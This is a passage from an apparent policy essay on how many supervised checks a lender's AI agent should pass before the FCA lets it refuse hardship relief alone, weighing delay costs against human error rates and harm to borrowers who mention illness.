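A small lender with 50 refusals a month would need six months to collect 299 checks and a year to collect 598. Its supplier might replace the model several times in that period. Taneja and Weber calculate that if the count restarted after every mistake, an agent that is wrong 2% of the time would need 965 approvals on average to get 149 in a row without a mistake. They concede that this is impractical for rare actions, and warn that people who get too many approval requests eventually switch the control off.

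Delay can also hurt borrowers, because the people the agent would replace make mistakes too. Suppose 3% of the relief team's refusals are wrong, but only 0.1% of the agent's would be. The lender starts in what *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calls shadow mode, where the agent proposes and a person decides. If the employees ignore the proposals and the FCA requires 598 checks, about 17 more borrowers will be wrongly refused than if the agent had decided from the start. If the FCA required only evidence that the agent was better than the team, 99 clean checks would be enough, and the number of extra wrongful refusals would fall to about three.

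So before choosing its thresholds, the FCA should measure the human error rate by having outsiders re-decide a sample of the employees' refusals too. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) notes that machines don't get tired and may be more reliable than people at repetitive work. It is fair to compare the AI with the relief team on an ordinary busy day, not with an ideal employee.

A better average isn't enough, though. If an agent were wrong in only 1% of refusals, but all its mistakes affected the 5% of borrowers who mention an illness, it would wrongly refuse one in five of them. Waiting also often does less harm than in the example. At tier 1 the agent already prepares each case and a person checks it, so a borrower may get a better decision than either would make alone. Waiting mostly costs the lender money, unless the need for approval delays decisions for borrowers.

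For decisions that a person can easily reverse, regulators could reasonably require only that the agent is no worse than the people it replaces, both overall and for borrowers who are ill. Within two months, the small lender could show that its agent meets this standard overall. But it sees only two or three refusals a month that mention an illness, so checking 99 of them would take more than three years. It should leave those cases to a person, which would cost it very little because there are so few.
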